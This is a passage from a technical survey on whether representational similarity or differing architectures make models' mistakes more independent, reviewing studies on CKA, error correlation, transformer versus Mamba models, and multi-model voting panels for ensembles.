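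Almudévar and Ortega also ran experiments with 58 image-recognition networks. In 12,459 comparisons between layers, they used model stitching to connect the early part of one network to the later part of another. They counted two layers as functionally similar if the stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Pairs of layers became almost certain to meet this threshold as their representational similarity approached 1, but many pairs with low representational similarity also met it.

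In another test, the networks sorted images into either 100 narrow classes or 20 broad ones. Functional similarity was almost always at least as high on the broad classes as on the narrow ones. Two models can therefore look similar on easy distinctions but differ on the fine ones that hard questions require.

None of the networks were transformers, and the researchers did not stitch together networks of different basic types. The 95% criterion compares overall accuracy, but two networks can be equally accurate and fail on different images. The experiments support the theory about what readouts can extract, but they did not test whether similar models make the same mistakes.

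### How well similarity predicts differences in output

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested 24 similarity measures on several tasks, including whether they track differences between models' outputs. For each dataset, they trained ten classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. They scored the similarity of each pair's last-layer representations and measured how far apart the two models' output probabilities were. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure orders the pairs perfectly by how similar their outputs are.

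On a task with two possible answers, differences in output are closely linked to shared mistakes. If two models have error rates q₁ and q₂ and disagree on a share D of the questions, they fail together on

d = (q₁ + q₂ − D) / 2

If two models each get 10% of the questions wrong and disagree on 8%, both are wrong on the same 6%. When the models' accuracies are fixed, less disagreement always means more questions that both get wrong.

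The table shows the correlations for BERT and SmolLM2, two language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, and for ResNet18, an image classifier. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) lists most of these results beside those of the new measures it introduces. Distance correlation resembles CKA but compares distances instead of inner products, and the neighbour measure is closely related to mKNN.

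| Measure | BERT | SmolLM2 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Linear regression | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

The best of these correlations are moderate and depend on the task. When the models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, CKA's correlation fell to 0.30 for BERT and 0.08 for SmolLM2. On the same task, its correlation with how often two models chose different labels was −0.01 for BERT and 0.12 for SmolLM2. Klabunde and colleagues found no measure that did well on all their tests.

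These conditions were favourable in some ways. Only the output layer can add differences between two models after the last layer. The models in each group also shared an architecture and training data, and the SmolLM2 classifiers all started from the same pretrained weights, so they were not independently trained. But models that differ only in their seeds are probably quite similar, so there is little variation for a measure to predict. Correlations could be higher among models from different developers, which this benchmark did not compare.

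Khandait and Gerken sometimes got better results by combining several layers of each model. One of their measures reached 0.74 for SmolLM2 but only 0.38 for BERT, lower than ordinary CKA. The best layers to combine also differed between tests, so a user would have to know in advance which ones to choose.

They also ran a harder test on BERT models that differed in both their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. They used the similarity measures to predict differences in the models' accuracy on unusual questions about antonyms and numbers. By the more favourable of two rank correlations, CKA reached 0.23 on antonyms and 0.12 on numbers, while the best new measure reached 0.41 and 0.20.

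### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) studied the question in 16 models from different developers. The models belong to eight families and have between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The main results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs, and the researchers used the two largest to check the effect of size. The models answered 200 problems from each of four tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). The researchers recorded each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

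Usama and Chang called a problem hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did. Similarity between models, measured by CKA, averaged 0.897 on the 201 hard problems and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones. The two largest models showed the same pattern, with 0.901 and 0.839. Usama and Chang consider this the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis predicts, because they would expect models to be most alike when representing the world correctly.

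The pattern depended on the subject. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 on misconceptions, but by only 0.007 on everyday situations. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). The researchers suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

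They also suggest that hard problems might make models more alike by spreading their attention more evenly over the prompt. In six models, attention was more even on harder problems, with moderate correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. Prompt length could also explain these correlations, because evenly spread attention scores higher on their measure when there are more tokens.

#### Similarity when one model is right

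The comparison most relevant to ensembles looks at one pair of models at a time. Usama and Chang divided the problems according to which of the two models answered correctly, then calculated CKA at the middle layers:

| Result for the pair | CKA |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.897 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |

The score was almost as high on problems where one model could have corrected the other as on those where both failed. It was higher when the models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). These differences may be unreliable because the groups varied in size, but the scores provide no evidence that similar representations force models to give the same answer.

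Based on the published counts of how many models solved each problem, the average pair of models both failed on an estimated 28.8% of the problems, compared with 24.1% if their errors had been independent. This corresponds to an average correlation between errors (φ) of about 0.2, which is weak even though the models' CKA was above 0.8 on both hard and easy problems.

Some of the recorded mistakes may have occurred because the software misread a model's answer, for example because of its format, and not because the model reasoned badly. Qwen-2.5-7B got 49.4% of the problems right, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model from the same family, got 55.0%. If the software did misread some answers, the models' errors would look less correlated than they were.

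#### Before and after the decision

Usama and Chang then divided each model's layers into two stages, split at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models was 0.875 before this split and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but turn it into an answer in different ways.

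This would explain how models with similar representations can make different mistakes, but the figures are hard to reconcile with others in the same study. The researchers also report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers and 0.917 for the deep ones, and they do not explain how late layers can score both 0.917 and 0.274. If the dividing line falls at different depths in different models, the lower figure could come from comparing layers that do not correspond. Because all the activations come from the end of the prompt, the result describes later layers and not the reasoning that a model writes out.

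#### Untrained networks

The researchers also compared copies of the models with random weights. On the same 800 problems, these untrained copies had an average CKA of 0.864, while the trained models had 0.612. Layer width can inflate CKA, but it barely affects nearest-neighbour overlap, which was also higher for the untrained models (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435).

Usama and Chang attribute the high scores to the design that transformers share. The prompts probably contribute too. Even an untrained transformer mixes the vectors of a prompt's tokens, so two prompts with many words in common tend to get similar vectors in any such network. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its guesses on multiple-choice questions would be unrelated to another network's. A high similarity score can therefore arise without shared knowledge or misconceptions.

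The researchers also conclude that training drives models apart, contrary to the Platonic hypothesis. This goes beyond the evidence, because the hypothesis concerns how trained models change as they become more capable. Similarity could fall early in training and rise later, and comparing only the start with the end would not show this.

#### Does shared information about correctness affect the answers?

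Similar representations might also lead to shared mistakes if they contained the same signs that a model is about to fail. Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the shared signal was weak.

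The researchers then removed the directions that the classifier relied on and checked whether the models' answers changed. Only 1.5% did, but this test used just the five problems that all 14 models had solved. That is at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one answer. In a larger test with eight models and problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of the answers changed.

The experiment is too narrow to support the researchers' conclusion that most of the similarity between models plays no causal role in their answers. It removed a few directions that predict success and left the rest of the shared representation in place. Without a comparison with the removal of random directions, it is also unclear whether 5.5% is more than any small disturbance would cause. By contrast, switching off a single attention head changed up to 63% of one model's answers, although the effect of such a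 large disturbance is weak evidence about correctness in particular.

### Sample size and the missing ensemble

Usama and Chang do not report debiased CKA, even though they compare a few hundred problems in models whose layers typically have thousands of units. If 3,000 units varied evenly, two unrelated models would score about 0.94 on the 201 hard problems. Real activations vary much less evenly, so their chance level is lower, but nobody can tell how much of the 0.897 reflects real similarity without calculating that level. Centring the activations, which Usama and Chang say reduces the problem, is already part of ordinary CKA and does not remove the bias.

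The difference in similarity scores between hard and easy problems is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The two groups of problems are nearly the same size, so chance should inflate both scores by a similar amount unless the activations vary along many more directions on hard problems. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584). But the paper gives the same two values for 5 and for 10 neighbours, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

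The results by subject are less certain because the 201 hard problems are split among four subjects, about 50 each, and chance scores rise as samples shrink. The same effect could help explain why trained models scored 0.612 on all 800 problems but at least 0.83 on groups of about 200, though the two calculations may also have used different layers.

Usama and Chang advise choosing models for an ensemble by how differently they answer, because they believe that differences in CKA have little to do with differences in mistakes. The advice is sensible, but they did not build an ensemble to test it. They also did not report whether pairs with higher CKA made more of the same mistakes, which they could have calculated from their data on all 91 pairs.

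The paper also confuses representations with answers when it argues that models' behaviour is most diverse on the problems they solve because CKA is lower there. By the paper's definition, at least ten of the 14 models give the same correct answer on an easy problem.

### Using a similarity score to predict joint failure

A nearly perfect match at every layer, including the last, would be good evidence that two models will fail on the same inputs. It would also probably mean that one is a copy or a lightly modified version of the other. Similarity scores of 0.8 or 0.9 between separately trained models are much weaker evidence, since the remaining difference may determine the answer. A low score doesn't show that two models will fail independently, as models A and C illustrate.

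Similarity scores also don't depend on which answers are right. Two models fail together less often if both learn a correct answer and more often if both learn the same misconception, but their similarity score could rise by the same amount in either case.

A better test would compare many separately trained models on the same questions, using debiased similarity scores. It would then check whether more similar pairs have a higher φ after accounting for their accuracy and any overlap in developers and training data. If they did, similarity scores could help identify risky pairs before anyone has collected questions with reliable answers. Neither Klabunde and colleagues nor Usama and Chang ran this test, so the claim that similar representations produce similar mistakes is plausible but unproven for large language models.

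## Whether a different architecture makes mistakes more independent

Similarity scores don't reliably identify models that will correct each other, so someone building an ensemble might choose models with different architectures instead. This could plausibly help, because a network that processes a text differently could misread different parts of it. But much of the evidence cited for "architectural diversity" comes from models that process their inputs in very similar ways.

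### Three things called architecture

*Architecture* can mean the type of layer, such as attention or a state-space layer. It can also mean a model family, as when people call Llama and Mistral different architectures, or the number and width of a model's layers.

Llama 2 and Mistral-7B are both transformers with very similar designs. A panel with both varies the developer, the training text and the training method, but hardly varies how information moves between tokens. If the two make different mistakes, the training data may be the reason. Kim and colleagues also use "base architecture" to mean a model family such as Llama or Mistral, so their estimate of the effect of sharing one gives little evidence about adding a state-space model to a panel of transformers.

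### The record in image classification

Most of the evidence on architecture and shared mistakes comes from image classifiers. For years nearly all of these were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers instead use attention between image patches.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. On 160 line drawings, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had the highest error consistency (κ = 0.79), although they belong to different families, connect their layers differently and have 121 and 18 layers respectively. On average, networks from the same family agreed slightly more in their errors than networks from different families. Two networks typically agreed more than two people did. The researchers warned that ensembles of such networks might be less effective than hoped.

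They also tested CORnet-S, a convolutional network that feeds some of its results back through the same layers, as parts of the brain do. On 1,280 images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, its κ with an ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.71. On the same images, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and was about 0.07 between either network and a person.

A larger comparison followed a year later, when Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images. For five of the sets, they compared a ResNet-50 with four other networks:

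| Compared with a standard ResNet-50 | Main difference | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Shape–texture conflict | Mean κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Family | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | Layer type | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | Training data | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
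| BagNet-9 | Uses only tiny patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Replacing convolution with attention lowered κ more than switching to a different convolutional family did on all five sets. Changing the training images while keeping the architecture lowered κ even more, though the difference was only 0.01 on silhouettes.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same images learn the same *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training set but fail elsewhere. For example, a network might recognise elephants by their skin texture, a shortcut that a vision transformer can learn as easily as a convolutional network can. BagNet-9 cannot use the same range of features, because it classifies an image from patches of 9 by 9 pixels without using their arrangement. On this account, a new architecture changes the mistakes when it prevents a network from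 learning the features that the others learned. The researchers acknowledge that the results could have other explanations.

The table probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary differences in data. The stylised training images are photographs repainted in the styles of paintings, so that texture no longer reveals the object. They differ from the original photographs much more than two collections of web text differ from each other. The stylised-image network is also likely to be far more accurate than a standard one on stylised test images, and κ cannot be high when two accuracies are far apart. The comparison lacks a second ResNet-50 trained from different starting weights, so it does not show how much two networks differ by chance alone.

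#### Comparing architecture with other changes

That baseline appears in the work of Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They collected 82 models and, for the main comparison, paired a ResNet-50 with others that also had an accuracy of 74–78% on ImageNet. For each pair, they measured the share of images that only one of the two models classified correctly. If both have accuracy p, that share is

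D = 2p(1 − p)(1 − φ)

so it directly reflects the error correlation φ. At 76% accuracy, independent models would split on 36.5% of the images, and a pair that split on 20% would have a φ of 0.45.

Pairs of models that differed only in their starting weights split least often. Splits became more common with changes in training settings, then architecture, then training objective, and were most common when the training data came from a different large collection. Architecture had an effect, but a smaller one than the objective or the data. These effects are hard to separate because a new architecture often needs new training settings, and the models that differed most tended to have both a new objective and new data. The architecture group also mixed vision transformers with several convolutional families.

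The most different model was ALIGN, which learned by matching images with text. It was 75.5% accurate and the ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate, but together they reached 83.4%. Models trained on different data were also better at different kinds of images. CLIP, another model trained on images and text, did better on manufactured objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on nature. A network with a different architecture was somewhat more confident on the images that only it got right, but those images did not fall into particular classes.

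The researchers then combined internal features from the ResNet-50 and a second network and counted how many a simple classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy. It needed 2,304 features when the second network was a retrained copy, 1,392 when it had a different architecture and 512 when it had different training data. Fewer features were enough when the two networks had learned different things, so the three second networks fell in the same order as they had for mistakes.

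#### When the members get better

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,477 ensembles of four networks with different architectures or training methods with 25 ensembles that each combined four separately trained copies of one design. When the members were equally good on average, the mixed ensembles did slightly better. But better members helped much more, and the best ensembles consisted of strong networks that rarely disagreed. Only three of the 25 uniform ensembles were trained on ImageNet, the harder of the two tasks, so the evidence there is limited.

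Abe and colleagues also found that mixed ensembles became less diverse as their members improved. They measured diversity as the members' average loss (a penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions) minus the ensemble's loss. Because a loss cannot be negative, this difference cannot exceed the members' average loss, so it must shrink as the members approach perfection. This can happen without any change in error correlation, since accurate models disagree less often even when their mistakes are independent. The finding is a good reason to prefer stronger members, but it doesn't show that strong models with different architectures make more correlated mistakes.

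Training large networks to disagree usually made their ensembles worse. On ImageNet, encouraging disagreement most strongly lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Large networks are confident and correct on most images, so making them disagree on those images can only harm the ensemble.

### Word predictions across three designs

The best-controlled comparison of language models with different layer types is of the probabilities they give to words. For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained three kinds of small model with six random seeds each: a Pythia-style transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV. Models with the same seed trained on the same passages in the same order, and all of them used the same tokenizer.

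The researchers then compared the log probabilities that the models gave to words in ordinary sentences. From training step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the correlation between models was at least 0.93, whether they differed in seed or in architecture.

This correlation is high partly because most of what determines a word's probability is easy to learn. Michaelov and colleagues could explain up to 98% of the variation across the models they tested from how common a word is, how often it follows the words before it and how close its meaning is to the context. Two models that have learned these regularities will correlate strongly even if they disagree on the few words that depend on a fact or a calculation. The models were also trained on only about two billion tokens each, far fewer than a modern language model. The result makes large differences in general behaviour unlikely, but it doesn't measure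 whether the models make the same mistakes.

Small differences in word predictions can still be systematic. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) used published Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models, all trained on the Pile, to predict the N400, a brain response that is typically stronger when a word is unexpected. One of the two recurrent designs, Mamba or RWKV, gave the best predictions on all six N400 datasets, and Mamba did better than Pythia at most model sizes. So architecture affects which words a model gives low probability. This matters for an ensemble only where it changes a model's answer.

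### Weaknesses in copying and recall

A state-space model stores earlier text in a state of fixed size, so its most predictable mistakes are in tasks that require exact details from the prompt. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* with models of about 8 billion parameters. They trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2 on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, then a transformer and a Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion. The models had the same width and training settings, but the transformers had 32 layers and the state-space models had 56.

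The table shows average accuracy on five tests of common sense and science, and accuracy on MMLU, a test with four-option questions on many subjects. For MMLU, the prompt began with five worked examples.

| Training tokens | Test | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion | Five other tests | 67.9% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| 1.1 trillion | MMLU | 46.3% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| 3.5 trillion | Five other tests | 68.1% | not trained | 70.6% |
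| 3.5 trillion | MMLU | 50.1% | not trained | 48.7% |

After the shorter training, the state-space models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing on MMLU. The usual format requires a model to name the letter of the right option, so it must track which letter belongs to which answer. Longer training nearly closed the gap.

The state-space models also had trouble with Phonebook, a task in which the model reads a list of names and numbers and has to give one person's number. More training did not solve this problem.

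These failures would make a state-space model's mistakes less correlated with a transformer's without making it useful in an ensemble with one. A model that guesses has a φ of about 0 with every other model, yet its votes carry no information. On Phonebook, the state-space model would add mistakes on questions that a transformer can answer. To help the ensemble, it also has to be right where the transformer is wrong. Waleffe and colleagues published average accuracies but not the overlap between mistakes, so their results cannot show how often this happens. Even with the nearly equal MMLU scores after longer training, the two models could be answering the same questions correctly or different ones.

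The researchers also trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. It was more accurate than the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 percentage points on average. A version extended to longer texts made no mistakes on phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. A few attention layers therefore appear to fix most of the weakness in recall. They may also make the hybrid's mistakes more similar to the transformer's, which would undercut the reason for choosing another architecture, but average scores don't measure that similarity.

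### What models do with a planted falsehood

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) reports how the answers of matched models overlap. It compares five pairs of Pythia and Mamba models, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same training text and tokenizer and were similar in size. The researchers tested them on 111 facts, such as capitals, currencies and who wrote famous books. They first asked each model for the fact alone, then gave it a text of 9 or 31 lines that contained a false version, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements. They used two worked examples in the prompt to tell the model to answer only from the text.

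The false statement appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the text, which gave 666 tests per model. In the largest pair, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 650 tests and Mamba in 566. In 90 tests, only Pythia repeated it, and in 6, only Mamba did. Pythia also repeated it more often in the other pairs above the smallest size. The researchers did not interpret the smallest pair because those models often could not use the text at all.

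When the text contained a true fact that the model had not known, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba gave it in 7 of 8 cases, which suggests that Mamba did not resist the falsehood simply because it had failed to read it. Pythia also repeated more falsehoods than Mamba about facts that both models knew. Sadi and colleagues conclude that the Mamba models weigh the text against what they already know, while the transformers almost always follow it. They acknowledge that Mamba may still read a line less reliably when it conflicts with a stored fact. Results from the longer texts support this concern, since the largest Mamba repeated the falsehood in 87% of tests when it came last but in 63% when it was in the middle.

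The Mamba models' resistance was also uneven across sizes and subjects. In the longer texts, they repeated the falsehood in 51%, 71%, 29% and 76% of tests, from the smallest model to the largest. They resisted more often for authors and chemical symbols than for capitals. The same tendency to answer from memory would cause a mistake when the text is right and the model's memory is wrong.

If repeating the falsehood counts as the error, the published counts give a φ between 0.07 and 0.24 for the four larger pairs. These values are low mostly because the two models in each pair have different error rates, so they are weak evidence that the errors are nearly independent. In the 1.4-billion-parameter pair, Pythia repeated every falsehood that Mamba repeated, and 462 others, but their φ is only 0.10, the highest value possible with those error rates.

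A majority vote would have lost most of the benefit of Mamba's resistance to the falsehood. In the longer texts, Pythia-2.8B repeated the falsehood in 95.5% of tests and the transformer Qwen2.5-3B in 99.4%, so both must have repeated it together in at least 94% of tests. In those tests, a majority vote of these two models and Mamba would have repeated it too, whatever Mamba answered. Mamba's different answers could still have served as a warning to someone who looked at the individual votes.

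#### Facts from memory

The questions without a text allow a more ordinary comparison. Sadi and colleagues do not report φ for them, but it can be calculated from how many facts each model got right and how many both got right. The last column shows the highest φ possible given the two models' accuracies.

| Pythia / Mamba | Both right | Only Pythia right | Only Mamba right | Both wrong | φ | Highest possible φ |
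|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 29 | 12 | 25 | 45 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 1B / 790M | 26 | 1 | 71 | 13 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 81 | 2 | 24 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 93 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The two largest models both failed on six facts, whereas independent models with the same accuracies would both fail on about one. Changing the layer type therefore did not make their mistakes independent. It may have made them somewhat less correlated, but testing this would require comparing the φ of 0.48 with the φ between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, which the study did not include. With 111 facts, each φ is also uncertain by about ±0.2.

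The researchers also gave the largest pair 200 obscure questions from a test called SimpleQA. Each model answered three correctly. Pythia gave false answers to 187 questions and Mamba to 195. They overlapped on 182, about as many as expected if their mistakes were independent. The questions were too hard to show whether the mistakes were related. The study does not report how often the two models gave the same false answer, which would be more useful to know.

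These results may be explained by two models trained on the same text lacking much of the same knowledge, whatever their architecture, but differing in how they use the text in a prompt. If so, a different architecture would help more with misleading documents than with obscure facts. The Pythia and Mamba models in these tests were small and had no instruction tuning, so this may not hold for the systems people use.

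None of these language-model studies reports φ, κ or CAPA between matched transformers, state-space models and hybrids, or builds a mixed ensemble to measure its gain. The values calculated from the counts of Sadi and colleagues come from a study with a different purpose and don't cover hybrids.

### What a mixed panel could gain

Suppose four equally accurate transformers have a φ of 0.5 between every pair. They count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 effective votes. Suppose two of them are then replaced with equally accurate state-space models, and φ stays at 0.5 for the two pairs of the same type but falls to 0.3 for the four mixed pairs. The average φ is now 0.37, and the panel counts as 1.9 votes. Even if the two types erred independently of each other, the panel would count as only 2.7 votes, because models of the same type would still share mistakes.

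Less accurate state-space models can cancel this gain. Suppose the four models estimate numbers without overall bias and the ensemble averages their estimates. The average has 62.5% of a single transformer's squared error in the uniform panel and 52.5% in the mixed one. If the state-space models' typical errors are 18% larger than the transformers', the mixed panel's figure rises to 62.5%, matching the uniform panel's. If they are 50% larger, it rises to 83%, unless the ensemble gives those models less weight.

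Voting can be less rewarding still. Take the earlier example of three 80%-accurate models that share one outcome on half of the yes-or-no questions, and suppose all three are transformers. Then replace one of them with a state-space model whose mistakes are completely independent:

| Panel | Majority right | Unanimous | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three transformers | 84.8% | 76% | 13.7% |
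| Two transformers and an 80%-accurate SSM | 84.8% | 60% | 4.0% |
| Two transformers and a 70%-accurate SSM | 83.2% | 54% | 6.7% |

Replacing the third transformer with a state-space model does not improve the majority vote. The third model decides the outcome only when the first two disagree, which happens on 16% of the questions. On those questions, the third transformer was already independent of the other two, so an equally accurate state-space model does no better. When both remaining transformers are wrong, they outvote the state-space model.

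Unanimous verdicts become much more reliable, even with the weaker model, but the panel agrees less often and leaves more disputed questions for someone to deal with. A different architecture could therefore be more useful for deciding which answers to check than for outvoting the other models. This result depends on how the transformers' mistakes overlap, and the mistakes of a real state-space model trained on similar text would not be fully independent of theirs.

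A third way to combine answers is to use the models' confidence, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did with image models. They added a CLIP model with 63.3% accuracy to a ResNet-50 with 76.2%, and the combination reached 77.7%. They first adjusted the models' probabilities so that confidence matched accuracy, which allowed the weaker model's answer to prevail when its confidence was justified. This method requires reliable probabilities, and the two models differed in data and objective as well as architecture.

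### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would measure the effects of a new seed, a new layer type and new training text on the same scale. Researchers would train transformers, state-space models and hybrids several times each, with the same tokenizer, number of training tokens and approximate size. They would train a second set of models on a different text collection with as little overlap as possible. All the models would then answer the same questions:

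| Pair of models | What differs | What its φ would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Two transformers, same text | Seed | The baseline |
| Transformer and state-space model, same text | Seed and layer type | The effect of the new layers |
| Transformer and hybrid, same text | Seed and part of the layers | The effect of keeping some attention |
| Two transformers, different text | Seed and data | The effect of new data |
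| Transformer and state-space model, different text | All three | Whether the effects add up |

The first row, the baseline, matters most because two training runs never give exactly the same model. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of baseline for internal features and found that changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. The experiment would test whether this is also true of mistakes.

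The models' accuracy also has to match, because a gap lowers φ even if the weaker model corrects none of the stronger one's mistakes. Researchers could save copies of each model during training and compare those with equal scores. They should match scores separately for each kind of question, because a state-space model could have the same average as another model while being better at recalling facts and worse at finding details in a prompt.

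The questions should include facts from memory, details from a supplied text, misleading texts and reasoning problems, all with carefully checked answers. With 10,000 questions, chance would typically move φ by about 0.01. Differences between training runs could move it more, so each design needs several runs. Six runs per design, as in the word-prediction study by Michaelov and colleagues, give 15 pairs within a design and 36 between any two designs.

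Finally, the researchers would build mixed and uniform panels of the same size and compare their accuracy and how often their unanimous verdicts are wrong. They should repeat the comparison after giving all the models the same instruction tuning, which could make their mistakes more alike.

A smaller version is already possible, because nine additional training runs of Pythia-410M are public and Mamba-370M was trained on the same text. Someone could test all of them on the 111 facts from Sadi and colleagues, preferably with several thousand more, and check whether φ is higher between two Pythia runs than between Pythia and Mamba. Waleffe and colleagues have also released the weights of their 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and hybrid models, so anyone can measure how much those two models' mistakes overlap.

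If φ were 0.60 between models with different seeds, 0.57 between models with different layer types and 0.40 between models trained on different text collections, an ensemble builder should look for models with different training data and not worry much about their layers. If changing the layer type lowered φ as much as changing the text did, at equal accuracy, adding a state-space model would be a good way to make the ensemble's mistakes more independent.

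## Choosing models for an ensemble by their measured mistakes

Most people who build an ensemble choose among finished models and can't control what each one learned. They need some sign that two models will fail on different questions, such as a different developer or model family, different prompts, differently worded answers or different past mistakes. Internal representations are a doubtful guide, because nobody has shown that they predict shared mistakes between language models.

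### Different roles for one model

The easiest way to vary a panel is to give copies of one model different roles. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, prompted three copies of Qwen2.5-14B to act as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert, and gave them 100 school mathematics problems. An embedding model turned each agent's written reasoning into a vector. The average cosine similarity between two agents' vectors was 0.888, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. A second embedding model gave 0.908 on 50 problems.

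Patel also reports an "effective rank" of 2.17 out of 3 and interprets it as roughly two independent lines of reasoning. But any three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.888 have an effective rank of about 2.2. If 0.888 were an error correlation, the three agents would be equivalent to only 1.08 independent votes. Neither the cosine nor the effective rank measures mistakes, since two texts about the same problem resemble each other even when they reach different answers. Patel gives no cosine for agents without roles, so the study can't show how much the roles changed the agents' similarity.

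The similarity scores did not improve the voting much either. Patel gave more weight to agents with more distinctive reasoning, which produced 87% accuracy in one run and 85% in another. When Patel made the vectors exactly perpendicular beforehand, accuracy was 83% and 84%. A plain vote among five samples from one agent reached 84% and 85%, so the differences are within the noise.

### Different families in a legal panel

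*Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) reports a clear gain from mixing model families. In one task of a legal contest, a model reads articles of the Japanese Civil Code and decides whether a statement follows from them. On 258 validation questions, nine "experts" from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families were each 80.2–84.9% accurate, and their majority vote was 91.9% accurate.

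Experts from different families disagreed on 17.5% of the questions, compared with 11.4% for experts from the same family. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two disagreeing experts is right. With an average accuracy of 83%, these rates correspond to an error correlation (φ) of about 0.38 across families and 0.59 within them.

Part of this difference comes from the panel's makeup. The nine experts used only six models, with Qwen3-235B appearing under three prompts and Llama-3.3-70B under two, so four of the 12 same-family pairs compared a model with itself. If those four pairs disagreed on 5% of the questions, the other eight would have disagreed on 14.6%, which is much closer to the rate across families.

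Changing only the prompt also helped. Llama-3.3-70B reached 87.2% in a vote among three prompts, although two of them scored only 80.2% and 80.6% alone. Prompts can therefore change which questions a model gets wrong, even if the roles in Patel's test produced similar-looking reasoning.

The reported gain from voting is probably too high, because the team chose the nine experts by searching through combinations on the same 258 questions used to measure it. If the disagreement rates describe these nine experts, the published figures imply that an average of at least seven were wrong when the vote failed. The panel would then have lost few votes by five to four, a pattern that searching for the best panel favours. The panel was 93.9% accurate on 82 new questions, so much of its accuracy carried over.

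In a related task, the team's software had to find the relevant articles itself and sometimes included irrelevant ones. The same panel answered 71 of 82 questions correctly, while Qwen3-235B alone answered 75 correctly. Alshehri and colleagues think the irrelevant articles led the weaker experts to wrong answers, and that these experts then outvoted the stronger ones.

### Different families in fact-checking

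Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found no benefit from crossing families. They gave four open-weight models the same evidence on 300 claims and asked whether it supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was not enough to decide. They compared the judges by error consistency (κ):

| Judge | Claims right, of 300 | κ with Qwen 9B | κ with Qwen 27B |
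|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | – | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 0.52 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

The most similar pair, Qwen 27B and Google's Gemma, came from different families. They gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong.

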